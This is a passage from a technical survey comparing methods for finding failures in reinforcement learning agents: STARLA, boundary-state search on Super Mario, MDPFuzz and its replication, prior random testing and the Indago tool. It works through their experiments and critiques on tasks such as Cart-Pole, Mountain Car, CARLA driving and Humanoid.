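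The comparison also depends on how failures are counted. According to He and colleagues, counting them by starting state is established practice, because a developer can reproduce a failure from its starting state and use it for retraining. Crossover hardly ever creates a new starting state. Apart from a few episodes altered at their first step, STARLA's 2,367 Cart-Pole failures must share the 1,500 starting states of the initial population, and about 490 of those had already led to failure in the initial random runs. Random testing draws a new start for each episode, so it would find more failures on Cart-Pole by this count. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat two crashes as different if either the start or the trajectory differs. STARLA could keep its advantage under that rule, provided that the different trajectories are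 real.

STARLA's search took 89 minutes on Cart-Pole and 65 minutes on Mountain Car. Random testing fails in about a third of Cart-Pole episodes, so it would need roughly 1,760 more episodes to find the 578 extra failures. If most of the search time is overhead, STARLA saves time only when an episode takes longer than about three seconds on Cart-Pole or seven seconds on Mountain Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues accept that random testing may do better in simple, fast simulators, but argue that the simulators that matter in practice are slow.

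Their agents also failed unusually often, in 33% and 13% of random episodes, and they expect much lower rates in practice. The Mountain Car agent that Kang and colleagues tested failed in only 1.1% of episodes, even though they counted every episode that did not reach the goal in time as a failure. At that rate, 1,500 initial episodes would contain about 17 failures, which would give the forest very few failures to learn from and crossover very few endings to reuse. Kang and colleagues describe STARLA but did not include it in their comparison, so its performance on such an agent remains unknown.

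### Rules that describe the failures

A developer can't easily tell what went wrong from a list of 2,367 failures, so Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a decision tree to distinguish the failures STARLA found from an equal number of successful random episodes. Each path through the tree gives a rule about which groups of states an episode visits. The median precision and recall were both about 99% on Cart-Pole, and 96% and 93% on Mountain Car.

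One Cart-Pole rule predicts a failure if the episode visits groups 12 and 23 but not group 5. The group numbers are only labels, so the researchers looked up the typical positions and angles in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right edge of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right. To catch the pole, the agent has to push the cart further right, which takes it off the track. In group 5, the cart is also right of centre, but it still has room to move and the pole is closer to upright.

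This explanation is believable, and it is useful because a developer could respond by training the agent to return to the centre earlier. The accuracy figures are less convincing because all the failures came from STARLA and all the successes came from random runs. A tree could score well partly by learning to recognise spliced episodes. Testing the rules on failures from ordinary random runs would show whether this happened.

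### Where STARLA can be used

STARLA needs an agent with a small set of discrete actions, because it compares Q-values action by action. The Parking agent's steering and throttle vary continuously, so a tester would first have to divide them into steps. The policy also has to be deterministic. The reward has to be informative, because if the agent earned 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the reward objective would rank all failures equally.

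Zolfagharian and colleagues class STARLA as data-box testing, but it also requires the agent's Q-values for every recorded state, which a supplier that shares training logs might not provide. The simulator must be able to start from the middle of an episode, and the tester has to tune the bucket width and three thresholds for each task. On Cart-Pole, the classifier became less accurate when trained on fewer than 670 episodes.

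Both benchmarks have very small states, with four numbers in Cart-Pole and two in Mountain Car, but the humanoid's starting state alone takes 47. Finding two states similar enough to splice would be much harder in a space that large.

### Finding dangerous states by backtracking

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) avoids invented trajectories by solving the task without using the agent. The tested agents play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which Mario runs to the right and has to jump over pits and enemies. The method starts with a depth-first search, which tries one action after another and goes back whenever it reaches a dead end.

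In an example from the paper, the search goes from the start, s₀, to s₁. One action there leads to a branch where every path ends in an unsafe state, so the search returns to s₁ and takes the other action. It continues to s₆ and s₇, returns to s₇ after trying another such branch, and then reaches the goal, s₁₀. The solution is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀. The boundary states are s₁ and s₇, where the search had to back out of an unsafe branch.

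A state is bad if no policy can avoid an unsafe state from there. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action can lead from it to a bad state. Mario is in a boundary state at the edge of a pit and in a bad state once he is falling into it.

If the same action can have several outcomes, the search has to repeat it. To see an outcome of probability p with confidence c, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

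repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 90%, that is 22. The guarantee covers one outcome at a time. With ten independent outcomes of this kind, the chance of seeing them all is only about 35%.

The simplest test replays the solution up to a boundary state and then gives control to the agent. The agent fails if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps (40 in the Mario experiments). The rest of the solution is evidence that the agent could have escaped, at least if the game behaves the same way again. STARLA's spliced episodes lack this evidence.

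Tappler and colleagues add two variations. Interval tests hand control to the agent at points on the solution's path a few steps before or after the boundary state. Action-coverage tests start k steps before the boundary state and try every sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. With five actions and k = 2, that makes 25 tests per boundary state. Action-coverage tests are less fair, because the forced actions may already have sent Mario into a pit when the agent takes over. Tappler and colleagues discard a test if the forced actions consistently end the game, but not if they merely make the end unavoidable.

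### How safely the Mario agents played

Tappler and colleagues trained three agents with different sets of moves. The "2-moves" agent could only run fast and jump to the right. The "basic" agent could also run slowly in both directions. The "right-complex" agent could not run left but could press up and down, which gave it the most actions. After 80,000 training episodes, they ran every test ten times.

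The 2-moves agent was the safest, failing about 10% of the simple boundary tests, compared with 38% for the right-complex agent. Interval tests exposed failures of the right-complex agent near two boundary states where the simple tests had found none. These percentages don't measure how often the agents fail in ordinary play, because an agent that fails at the edge of a pit may always jump early and never stand there in its usual games.

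Across all agents, training stages and tests, the correlation between average reward and failure frequency was −0.7. Agents with higher rewards therefore tended to be safer, but after 20,000 episodes the safest agent had the lowest reward.

Tappler and colleagues also tried to make the agents safer by changing the reward. They kept the 25-point penalty for losing a life but rewarded progress less often, so that the penalty would matter more. After 20,000 episodes, the new agents were less safe in all comparisons but one. However, the right-complex agent now got past a boundary state where it had failed under the original reward, an improvement that an overall failure rate would not have shown.

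Agents trained on the game's second level did much worse. That level has more boundary states, and even the 2-moves agent, which was again the safest, failed almost every time at several of them.

The method's main weakness is that it finds dangers only along one solution. If the search happens to choose the right action every time, it never backtracks and finds no boundary states, however dangerous the level is. Mazouni and colleagues make the same point and add that the search can require a lot of computation on difficult tasks. The search on the first level took a few minutes on a laptop, but it used only the simplest agent's two moves. It would be far slower with many actions, and continuous steering has infinitely many.

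Zolfagharian and colleagues raise similar objections and also claim that the method works only for agents with a stochastic policy. This last claim seems mistaken, because a deterministic agent can also take over at a boundary state, and if the game is deterministic too, one run per test is enough.

### Varying the solution to test performance

An agent can survive and still play badly, so Tappler and colleagues test performance by using a genetic algorithm to turn the one solution into many different ways of playing the level. The candidates are sequences of actions without states. Crossover joins the beginning of one sequence to the end of another, while mutation inserts, removes, changes or appends up to 15 actions at a time. The game then executes the new sequence and determines the states, so the resulting trajectory is valid even if the play is terrible. This avoids the validity problem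 of STARLA.

The fitness of an action sequence τ is a weighted sum:

F(τ) = 2 × coverage + 1.5 × positive reward + 1 × (1 − size of negative reward).

Coverage is the number of states that no earlier generation had visited. All three terms lie between 0 and 1, and the largest weight goes to coverage because the aim is to reach many different situations. The search ran for 50 generations of 50 sequences, keeping the fittest from each generation. The search took a few hours on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster.

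In the performance test, the tester replays the first 20 actions of a kept sequence, lets the agent play on, and compares its total reward with that of the original sequence. The tester then repeats this with the first 40 actions, the first 60 and so on. This gives a rough measure of regret without a second agent. If the agent earns less, it has room for improvement, because the sequence shows that a higher reward was achievable. Even an agent that earns more may be far from the best possible, because the sequences were not optimised for reward alone.

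When the agents took over early in the first level, only the 2-moves agent with 80,000 episodes of training beat the sequences. None of the agents came close after 20,000 episodes, and the basic agent hardly improved with more training. On the second level, the agents caught up only when they took over near the end. This is weak evidence of skill, because the replayed actions had already got Mario past several dangerous places. Both totals also include the reward from the replayed part, so the difference between them has to shrink as that part grows.

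If a depth-first search cannot solve the task, the tester can start the genetic algorithm from a recording of a human player. Such a recording is enough for performance tests, but a single successful one contains no backtracking, so it provides no boundary states.

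## Fuzzing starting conditions, and the return of random testing

Fuzzing requires less than STARLA, which needs the agent's Q-values, or the backtracking method, which needs a game that a search program can solve. A fuzzer takes inputs that a program already handles, changes them slightly at random, and runs the program on the results to see whether it crashes. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applied this technique from ordinary software testing to decision-making agents. Its fuzzer changes only the starting configuration, and the tester needs to observe only the states the agent passes through and its total reward.

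Pang and colleagues did not interfere later in the episode because a good driving agent recovers from isolated mistakes. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they forced an agent to steer hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames of 1,000 ten-second drives. Forcing 1% of the frames caused no collisions, and forcing half of them caused collisions in only 11.5% of drives. They therefore ignored odd decisions and counted only outcomes such as collisions and falls.

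### One iteration of MDPFuzz

The tester first samples random starts for two hours to build a pool. For each start, MDPFuzz runs the agent once from the start itself and once from a slightly altered copy, then computes

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖,

where r and r′ are the two total rewards and ‖Δs‖ is the size of the alteration. High sensitivity means that a small change to the start makes a large difference to the outcome.

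Each iteration then works as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. Choose a start from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three starts have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, the first has a 60% chance.
2. Mutate it. In CARLA, this means slightly shifting the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles.
3. Check that the new start is valid, and run the agent from it.
4. If the agent fails, record the start as a failure.
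5. If the agent passes, add the new start to the pool if it earned less than its parent or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states. If the parent earned 80, a child that earns 72 enters the pool, while one that earns 85 enters only if its states are unfamiliar.
6. Compute the sensitivity of any start added to the pool, which takes further runs.

The reward rule works like hill climbing from many points at once. A start that leads to failure never enters the pool, so the fuzzer doesn't mutate it, but it can still mutate that start's parent and find a very similar failure.

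Measuring unfamiliarity directly would mean comparing each new sequence with all earlier ones. In CARLA, that took 54 seconds per sequence once there were 1,000 to compare with. Pang and colleagues instead use Gaussian mixture models, which describe a cloud of data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters and give a density for any point. One model covers single states and the other covers pairs of consecutive states. Together they give the density of a whole sequence:

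d = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ).

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. Pairs are enough because the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the next state does not depend on anything before the current one. The calculation takes 0.25 seconds, regardless of how many sequences came before.

A sequence counts as novel if its density d is below 0.01. In an example from the paper, a sequence has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz adds its start to the pool and updates both models. The update raises the density there to 0.048, so similar sequences no longer count as novel.

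### The twelve-hour campaigns

Pang and colleagues tested five agents, not all of them trained by reinforcement learning. One was a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. In Coop Navi, three agents have to reach landmarks without hitting each other, and in BipedalWalker a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The table gives averages over three twelve-hour campaigns.

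| Agent | Steps per episode | Mutated starts | Failures | Failures per 1,000 mutated starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,477 | 162 | 47 |
| CARLA, imitation of expert driving | 200 | 3,167 | 88 | 28 |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,602 | 124 | 19 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,543 | 136 | 0.8 |
| Coop Navi | 100 | 531,200 | 81 | 0.15 |

The experiments did not include purely random testing, but the initial sampling gives a rough idea of what it would have found. Two hours of sampling on the first CARLA agent produced one crash. At that rate, twelve hours would produce about six, compared with 162 for MDPFuzz. At least half of the sampling runs were used to measure sensitivity, so purely random testing might have found two or three times as many crashes, but still far fewer than MDPFuzz.

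Pang and colleagues also ran MDPFuzz without its novelty rule and found fewer failures. They report that on ACAS Xu this version found almost nothing new after four hours and soon ran out of starts to mutate, while the full version found 37 more failures. Running out of starts is odd, because the published algorithm never removes one from the pool.

To repair the ACAS Xu networks, the researchers labelled the crashes by hand with the actions that would have avoided them, then retrained the networks on the labelled crashes and on randomly sampled sequences. A new twelve-hour campaign found 29 failures, down from 139, and the average reward on 3,000 random starts did not fall.

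### Repeating the experiments

Mazouni, Gotlieb, Spieker and Acher (2024) checked these results in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and found serious bugs in the published code. In Coop Navi, the program stored a reference to each start instead of a copy. The stored state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled with final states in which the agents had already collided or finished. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. Only BipedalWalker had a version without the novelty rule, and that version wasted time calculating densities it didn't use.

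They repaired the code and reran the campaigns on the four tasks. The plain fuzzer, without the novelty rule, now found more failures than MDPFuzz on every task except CARLA. When they left the Coop Navi bugs in place, MDPFuzz found more failures on that task, as in the original paper. They conclude that the bugs were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

The plain fuzzer has an advantage when testing time is fixed, because it doesn't compute densities. On most tasks, it ran as many tests in under six hours as MDPFuzz did in twelve. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore also reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description and ran each for 5,000 tests, however long they took. They added random testing and three more tasks: Cart-Pole; Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently after a random initial push; and Taxi, where the agent carries a passenger across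 a grid.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks, and all three methods tied on Lunar Lander. The plain fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, with 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. Calculation time cannot explain the difference between the two fuzzers, because every method ran the same number of tests. One possible reason is that MDPFuzz's novelty rule adds many starts that the agent handles comfortably, so MDPFuzz runs tests on mutations of those instead of starts closer to a failure.

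The novelty score is also crude. Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most densities were close to either zero or infinity, as one would expect from multiplying so many fractions. In an episode of 100 states, 99 fractions of 0.9 multiply to 0.00003, while 99 fractions of 1.1 multiply to about 12,500. The density also depends on the choice of units, because measuring one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres divides every fraction by 100. Changing the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference, and none of 20 combinations of the other two settings was clearly best.

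The score can also take very long to compute. When Lin and colleagues tried MDPFuzz on a humanoid whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps, analysing a single test took about 553 seconds. Preparing 2,000 starts would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched off the novelty rule.

The replication therefore supports the claim that mutating starting conditions finds failures in many kinds of agent. It also adds the missing evidence that this usually finds more failures than random testing. It contradicts the claim that the novelty rule helps, but Lin and colleagues cite the replication as verifying that the rule is effective but slow.

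Random testing may still find kinds of failure that fuzzers miss. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's two-dimensional plots for CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures found by random testing were widely spread, while those found by the fuzzers formed tighter groups. Such plots can distort these patterns, especially for CARLA, where each starting condition consists of 406 numbers.

The tie on Lunar Lander surprised the researchers. They ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starts, and about 0.5% failed. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, such as one corner of the range, which a fuzzer should have been able to exploit. The researchers did not explain the tie, but noted that this agent's failures were by far the hardest to find.

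### When every passing test earns the same reward

A fuzzer of this kind relies on differences in reward, which can disappear as an agent improves. In the version of Cart-Pole that Lin and colleagues used, every passing start earns 500 points. If a start and its mutated copy both pass, the start's sensitivity is |500 − 500| = 0, so the fuzzer cannot use sensitivity to rank such starts. A mutated copy can earn less than a passing start only if the agent fails, by which point the tester has found the failure.

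Mutating passing starts may even be worse than drawing new ones. If failures cluster, the neighbours of a passing start will usually pass too. On Cart-Pole, MDPFuzz needed an average of 2,341 tests to find its first failure, while random testing needed 492.

Even when reward varies between passing tests, it can be a poor guide to failures. On Lunar Lander, the agent earned low rewards from some starts near the middle of the range, but most of its failures were in one corner. On Mountain Car, low-reward starts surrounded the failures and led MDPFuzz towards them. MDPFuzz needed 96 tests there, compared with 2,177 for random testing.

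These results seem to conflict with the replication, in which both fuzzers beat random testing on Cart-Pole, but the two studies used different agents and different measures. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose reliable agents, and their Cart-Pole agent failed in 0.23% of random tests. The Cart-Pole agent in the replication must have failed more often, since its failures were much easier to find than those of the Lunar Lander agent, which failed in 0.5%. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted all failures in 5,000 tests, so a fuzzer could score well by finding many failures close together, whereas Lin and colleagues stopped at the first failure.

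### Spreading the tests apart

A tester who cannot use the reward can still choose new tests based on the positions of earlier ones. Adaptive random testing, which dates from 2001, places each new test far from those that have passed, on the assumption that failures form continuous regions.

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the original algorithm, which draws several random candidates, measures the distance from each to its nearest earlier test, and runs the candidate with the largest such distance. If one candidate is 3 units from its nearest test and another is 5 units from its nearest test, the algorithm runs the second, even if the first is further from all the other tests.

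The potential gain is limited, a subject that *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) examines for several measures of success. A short argument gives the limit for the number of tests before the first failure. Suppose failures fill a share p of the configuration space and could be anywhere in it. Each test then has a probability p of hitting them, so N tests have at most a probability Np of finding a failure, however cleverly the tester places them. The chance of still having found nothing is at least 1 − Np. Adding up these chances from N = 0 to N = 1/p gives

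expected number of tests ≥ about 1/(2p).

Random testing needs 1/p tests on average to find a failure, where p is the probability that a random test fails. Spreading the tests out can reduce that number by at most half, unless the tester knows something about where the failures are.

Huang and colleagues reviewed 140 papers and reported that adaptive random testing generally needs fewer tests than random testing. Most of the evidence comes from problems much simpler than testing an agent. Of the 73 papers that simulated failures in numerical settings, 96% used two dimensions, and no single dimension count above four appeared in more than four papers. More than 55 studies used artificial faults, but only 12 detected real ones.

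According to the survey, choosing each test can also take more time than the method saves. This matters much less for an agent whose episodes take ten seconds than for a program that runs in a millisecond, so the method may suit agents better than the ordinary programs its inventors designed it for.

### Prior random testing

Prior Random Testing, the method of Lin and colleagues, adds a human judgement about where the agent is most likely to fail. The tester decides which starts make the task hardest, and the method tests those early while still covering the whole space evenly. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) defines failure-based testing as choosing tests using information about the shape, number or location of failure regions, and Prior Random Testing uses location.

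In one dimension, it places each test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. Suppose the range is from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest test, while the midpoint of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its neighbours. The test after that is 0.5, because the midpoint of the new gap from 0.7 to 1 is only 0.15 from its neighbours.

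The edges have an advantage because an edge has a neighbouring test on only one side. This suits tasks whose hardest starts lie at the extremes. In Cart-Pole, the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and moving fast, with the pole already tilting. In Lunar Lander, they have the strongest initial pushes.

In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be at the bottom of the valley with no speed, which is in the middle of the range. Lin and colleagues therefore reverse each half of the range. Positions run from −1 to 0, so a test planned for −1 or 0 moves to −0.5, and one planned for the middle moves to an edge. The tests stay evenly spaced, but the early ones now fall in the middle.

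Finding the emptiest point in many dimensions would take too much computation, so the method sets one coordinate at a time:

1. Find the emptiest place along each coordinate separately.
2. Choose the coordinate where that place is emptiest relative to its range, and give the new test a value close to it.
3. Keep only the earlier tests that are nearest to the new value on that coordinate.
4. Repeat with the remaining coordinates and the remaining tests.

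With n earlier tests and M coordinates, step 3 keeps a fraction of about n^(−1/M) of those tests. For 100 tests in two dimensions, it keeps a tenth, so the second coordinate depends on only about ten nearby tests. For 1,000 tests of a humanoid with 47 coordinates, it keeps 86%, so the method hardly distinguishes nearby tests from distant ones.

The method never uses the agent's results, so a tester can generate the whole list of tests in advance and run it on many machines at once, as with random testing. However, a failure found early does not influence later tests.

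### Tests needed to find the first failure

Lin and colleagues compared their method with random testing and four others:

- MDPFuzz
- CureFuzz, a fuzzer that replaces the density calculation with a learned curiosity score
- QD, a quality-diversity search from *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*
- G-Model, which trains a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, to produce tests

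The experiments used only agents that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests, and each experiment was repeated 20 times. The humanoid in this study has to walk, and its starting pose and velocities differ from the standard ones by at most 0.01.

| | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Average tests to first failure: Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
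| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 (no novelty rule) |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Random testing had a lower average than the other four methods on Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander. On Humanoid, only CureFuzz had a lower average than random testing, and the difference was small. G-Model found a failure on Mountain Car in only one of its 20 attempts.

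Prior Random Testing used 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. It also had the lowest average on every task except Mountain Car, where MDPFuzz needed 96 tests. But Lin and colleagues did not count the 2,000 random passing starts that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz each began with. Including them raises the MDPFuzz figure to 2,096, almost as many as random testing needed. At the Mountain Car agent's failure rate, 2,000 random tests have a 67% chance of containing a failure, so a tester would often have found one before the fuzzing began.

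The Humanoid result is less certain. The new method's advantage over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant, and random testing seems to have taken more tests than expected through bad luck. At a rate of 112 failures in 100,000 tests, random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, and against this figure the new method's reduction in tests falls to 41%. The new method was more predictable, though. Its slowest attempt took 1,461 tests, compared with 3,069 for random testing and almost 8,000 for CureFuzz and QD.

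The measure also disadvantages some competing methods. Once QD finds a failure, it concentrates on mutating that failure and finds many more nearby. The measure gives no credit for these, although QD did miss one region of Cart-Pole failures completely.

### How much depends on the tester's judgement

Spreading out the tests can save at most half of them when the failures could be anywhere. The savings on Cart-Pole and Lunar Lander were 87%, so the early tests must also have used starting conditions where these agents failed. On Humanoid, spreading alone could account for the 41% saving, so the judgement may have contributed little. Assuming that the extremes are hardest helps little with 47 coordinates, because two extremes for each give about 140 trillion combinations.

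A roughly correct judgement about where failures lie can still help. Lin and colleagues expected the failures on Mountain Car to be centred near a position of −0.5. They were centred near −0.3, and the method still beat random testing easily. The researchers did not test a completely wrong judgement. If the failures were in the middle and the method favoured the edges, it could start out slower than random testing.

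The range of starting conditions also affects the result. Suppose a lander fails only after very strong pushes. If the range barely includes those pushes, the failures will lie at its edge, where the method tests first, but if the tester doubles the range, many of the failures will lie well inside it. Lin and colleagues allowed pushes of up to 1,500 units in each direction, while Mazouni and Gotlieb allowed 1,000.

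The more basic problem is that an agent may pass a hard task and fail an easier one. Eniser and colleagues looked for such cases in three well-trained agents, fixing every random event so that luck could not explain the difference. They made tasks harder by adding a car to a highway, raising the ground beneath a lander, or making the terrain rougher for a walking robot. On the highway task, they found an average of 71 starts per 24-hour run where the agent crashed but passed a harder version. The averages were 59 for the lander and 13 for the walking robot.

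Lin's Cart-Pole agent behaved similarly. Its failures were mostly on the left, although the task is symmetric, so it failed some starts while passing others that were exactly as hard. A person judging difficulty would have no reason to expect this. Lin and colleagues cite Eniser's results as their reason for spreading tests over the whole space as well as favouring hard tasks.

Favouring hard tasks also increases the risk of testing impossible ones. In Eniser's lander experiments, at least half of the failures were unavoidable from the states the tester had generated. On a new task, Prior Random Testing therefore needs a way to check solvability, such as the separate agents that Lin and colleagues published.

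### Blocks and scattered points

Whether spreading tests out helps depends on the shape of the failure regions. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes three patterns in ordinary software: compact blocks, long narrow strips, and scattered points. Earlier researchers thought blocks and strips were more common than points.

When failures form a large block, each passing test makes failure less likely over a wide area around it. If the same total volume of failures is scattered in thousands of specks, a passing test gives almost no information about where they are, so spreading tests out is hardly better than choosing them at random. Mutation has the same limitation, because a start near a speck may look no different from any other passing start.

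To see which failure pattern agents show, Lin and colleagues trained agents for Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, using three training algorithms for each task, and ran up to 100,000 tests per agent. Block-shaped failure regions appeared roughly where the researchers had expected them, and different training algorithms produced similar blocks on the same task. This is good evidence that the difficulty of a task affects where agents fail, whichever algorithm trained them. But agents also had scattered failures far from the places the researchers had judged hard. Prior Random Testing found these inefficiently, and only because it spreads its tests evenly.

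These three tasks have only two or four coordinates. The humanoid has 47, too many for any practical number of tests to cover, so Lin and colleagues did not try to map its failure regions. They plotted its failures on two coordinates, where the failures appear in two groups. However, they chose that pair from 1,081 because it made the failures look most clustered, and among so many pairs, some would look clustered by chance.

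## Indago: evolutionary search on a model of the agent's failures

Indago, Biagiola and Tonella's testing tool, mutates starting configurations, scores them with a failure predictor, and runs the agent only on the highest-scoring ones. A fuzzer runs the agent on every mutated configuration, although the agent succeeds in most of those runs. Indago uses the predictor as the fitness function of a search, so it can turn a harmless configuration into a dangerous one step by step. Guided sampling uses the same kind of predictor to rank random configurations, so it is limited to those the generator produces.

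### Training the classifier

Indago's failure predictor f is a small neural network fitted to the configurations and outcomes in the training log. Unlike Uesato and colleagues' predictor, it receives no information about which version of the agent produced each outcome. Biagiola and Tonella drop the earliest part of the log, when the agent fails in nearly every configuration.

The remaining failures are rare. Without the first 30% of the Parking log, about 6,150 episodes remain, of which 206 are failures, so a network that always predicted success would be right 97% of the time. To prevent this, Indago gives each class the weight

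weight = N / (2 × number of episodes in the class),

where N is the total number of episodes. Each Parking failure then has a weight of about 15 and each pass about 0.5, so one failure counts as much as 29 passes.

Biagiola and Tonella tried nine cut-offs for the early episodes and four network depths. They chose the classifier with the highest precision (the share of predicted failures that were real), because every false alarm wastes a simulator run. They also required a recall (the share of real failures that were predicted) of at least 10%.

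| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 8,789 | 6,965 | 11,274 |
| Failures after removing the first 30% | 206 | 270 | 194 |
| Share of the log removed for the chosen classifier | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Precision | 24% | 62% | 25% |
| Recall | 17% | 48% | 12% |

These classifiers are weak, but Biagiola and Tonella argue that a search can still use them, because it needs only the direction in which failure becomes more likely.

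### Simulator runs with and without the classifier

With the settings that Bartlett and colleagues later used, a genetic algorithm scores about 2,500 candidates to produce one test, or 250,000 for 100 tests. Running the agent on every candidate would take 29 days at ten seconds per episode. With the classifier, the agent runs only 100 times, which takes 17 minutes, and the searches add another eight minutes at five seconds each.

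The real saving is smaller, because a search that ran the agent could stop as soon as it found a failure. It would also return only confirmed failures, while many of Indago's 100 tests turn out to be harmless. If the developer didn't keep the training log, the tester would first have to run thousands of episodes to collect data for the classifier.

### Two algorithms, two kinds of seed and two kinds of mutation

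The hill-climbing version of Indago produces one test as follows:

1. Start from a random configuration or from one on which the agent failed during training.
2. Make several mutated copies, applying only mutations that keep the configuration valid.
3. Score the copies and the current configuration with the classifier, and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the time runs out, then run the agent on the result.

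The genetic algorithm uses the usual selection, crossover and mutation, with the classifier's output as the fitness. From each pair of parents and their two children, it keeps the best. To stop the population from becoming too uniform, it also replaces the worst members with other recorded failures, or with random configurations if the tester supplied no failures. When the time runs out, Indago tests the agent on the highest-scoring configuration.

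A recorded failure is a useful seed even if the agent has since learned to handle it, because one well-chosen change may make the agent fail again.

The simpler kind of mutation picks a setting at random and changes it. The other uses saliency, which measures how strongly each input affects the network's prediction:

saliency of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

This is the slope of the predicted failure probability as input i increases. Indago changes the setting with the steepest slope, increasing it if the slope is positive and decreasing it if the slope is negative. Indago has eight versions, one for each combination of two algorithms, two kinds of seed and two kinds of mutation.

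### One mutation on a Parking configuration

Take a recorded failure in which the target is spot 20, other cars occupy spots 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19, and the agent's car starts at the centre with heading 0. Suppose the classifier gives it a failure probability of 0.30. This probability and the slopes below are invented.

| Input | Current value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Target spot | 20 | −0.01 |
| Heading | 0 | +0.40 |
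| Spot 18 occupied | 0 (free) | +0.10 |
| Position x | 0 | −0.05 |
| Position y | 0 | +0.03 |

The heading has the steepest slope, and that slope is positive, so Indago increases the heading by a random amount between 0 and 1. If that amount is 0.5, the car faces the opposite way. The new heading is below the limit of 1, so the configuration is valid. If the classifier scores it at 0.65, the hill climber keeps it, calculates the slopes again and perhaps fills spot 18 next. If the score drops to 0.20, the hill climber discards the change. The score can drop because a slope only describes the effect of small changes, and half a turn is a large one.

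Saliency also depends on the inputs' units. If the configuration recorded the heading in degrees, the heading's slope would be 0.40/360, or about 0.001, and Indago would fill spot 18 first. A tester should therefore put all inputs on comparable scales before comparing their slopes.

### The Humanoid and DonkeyCar tasks

Biagiola and Tonella tested Indago on Parking and two other tasks, which several later studies reuse. In Humanoid, one of these tasks, the agent controls 17 joints of a two-legged robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and must walk as fast as possible without falling. A configuration consists of 24 numbers for the robot's initial position and joint angles and 23 for its velocities. Each may differ from its standard value by at most 0.03. The agent fails if the height of the robot's abdomen leaves the range from 1 to 2 within 300 steps.

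This task differs from the 2018 Humanoid task, in which Uesato and colleagues' agent only had to stay standing, so failure rates and search results from the two are not comparable.

In DonkeyCar, the camera-based driving task, a configuration describes a road as 12 command-value pairs. For example, the pairs (S, 2), (DY, 15.2), (L, 3) describe two units of straight road followed by three units that each turn left by 15.2 degrees, or 45.6 degrees in total.

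A valid road begins and ends with a straight section and never crosses itself. It has at least three curves, one of which turns by at least 120 degrees, and none turns by more than 170. Most random lists of commands would break at least one of these rules. Changing a left curve into a right one often keeps a road valid, which gives mutation-based search an advantage over sampling.

### Failures found in 100 tests

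Biagiola and Tonella repeated every run of 100 tests ten times. Guided sampling and Indago had five seconds to search for each configuration on Parking and Humanoid, and 30 seconds on DonkeyCar. Guided sampling used this time to draw and score random configurations. The whole experiment took 210,000 episodes on a university computing cluster.

| Average failures per 100 tests | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
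|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing, saliency, random seeds | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing, saliency, failure seeds | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm, saliency, random seeds | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm, saliency, failure seeds | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing with saliency and failure seeds, and their headline result of 50% more failures than guided sampling is for this version. In the table, it found 27 failures over the three tasks, 42% more than the 19 found by guided sampling. The increase becomes 50% if the averages per task are first rounded to 9 and 6. All of the gain comes from Humanoid and DonkeyCar, since the two methods tied on Parking.

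The researchers attribute this pattern to differences in the configurations. Random Parking layouts are quick to generate and consist mostly of discrete choices, so guided sampling can score many of them and find one where the agent fails. Humanoid has 47 continuous settings, too many for random draws to cover well. On DonkeyCar, guided sampling loses time generating valid roads.

The genetic algorithm with failure seeds found by far the most failures on Parking and DonkeyCar. Failure seeds were significantly better than random seeds in 21 of 60 comparisons of failure counts and diversity, and never significantly worse.

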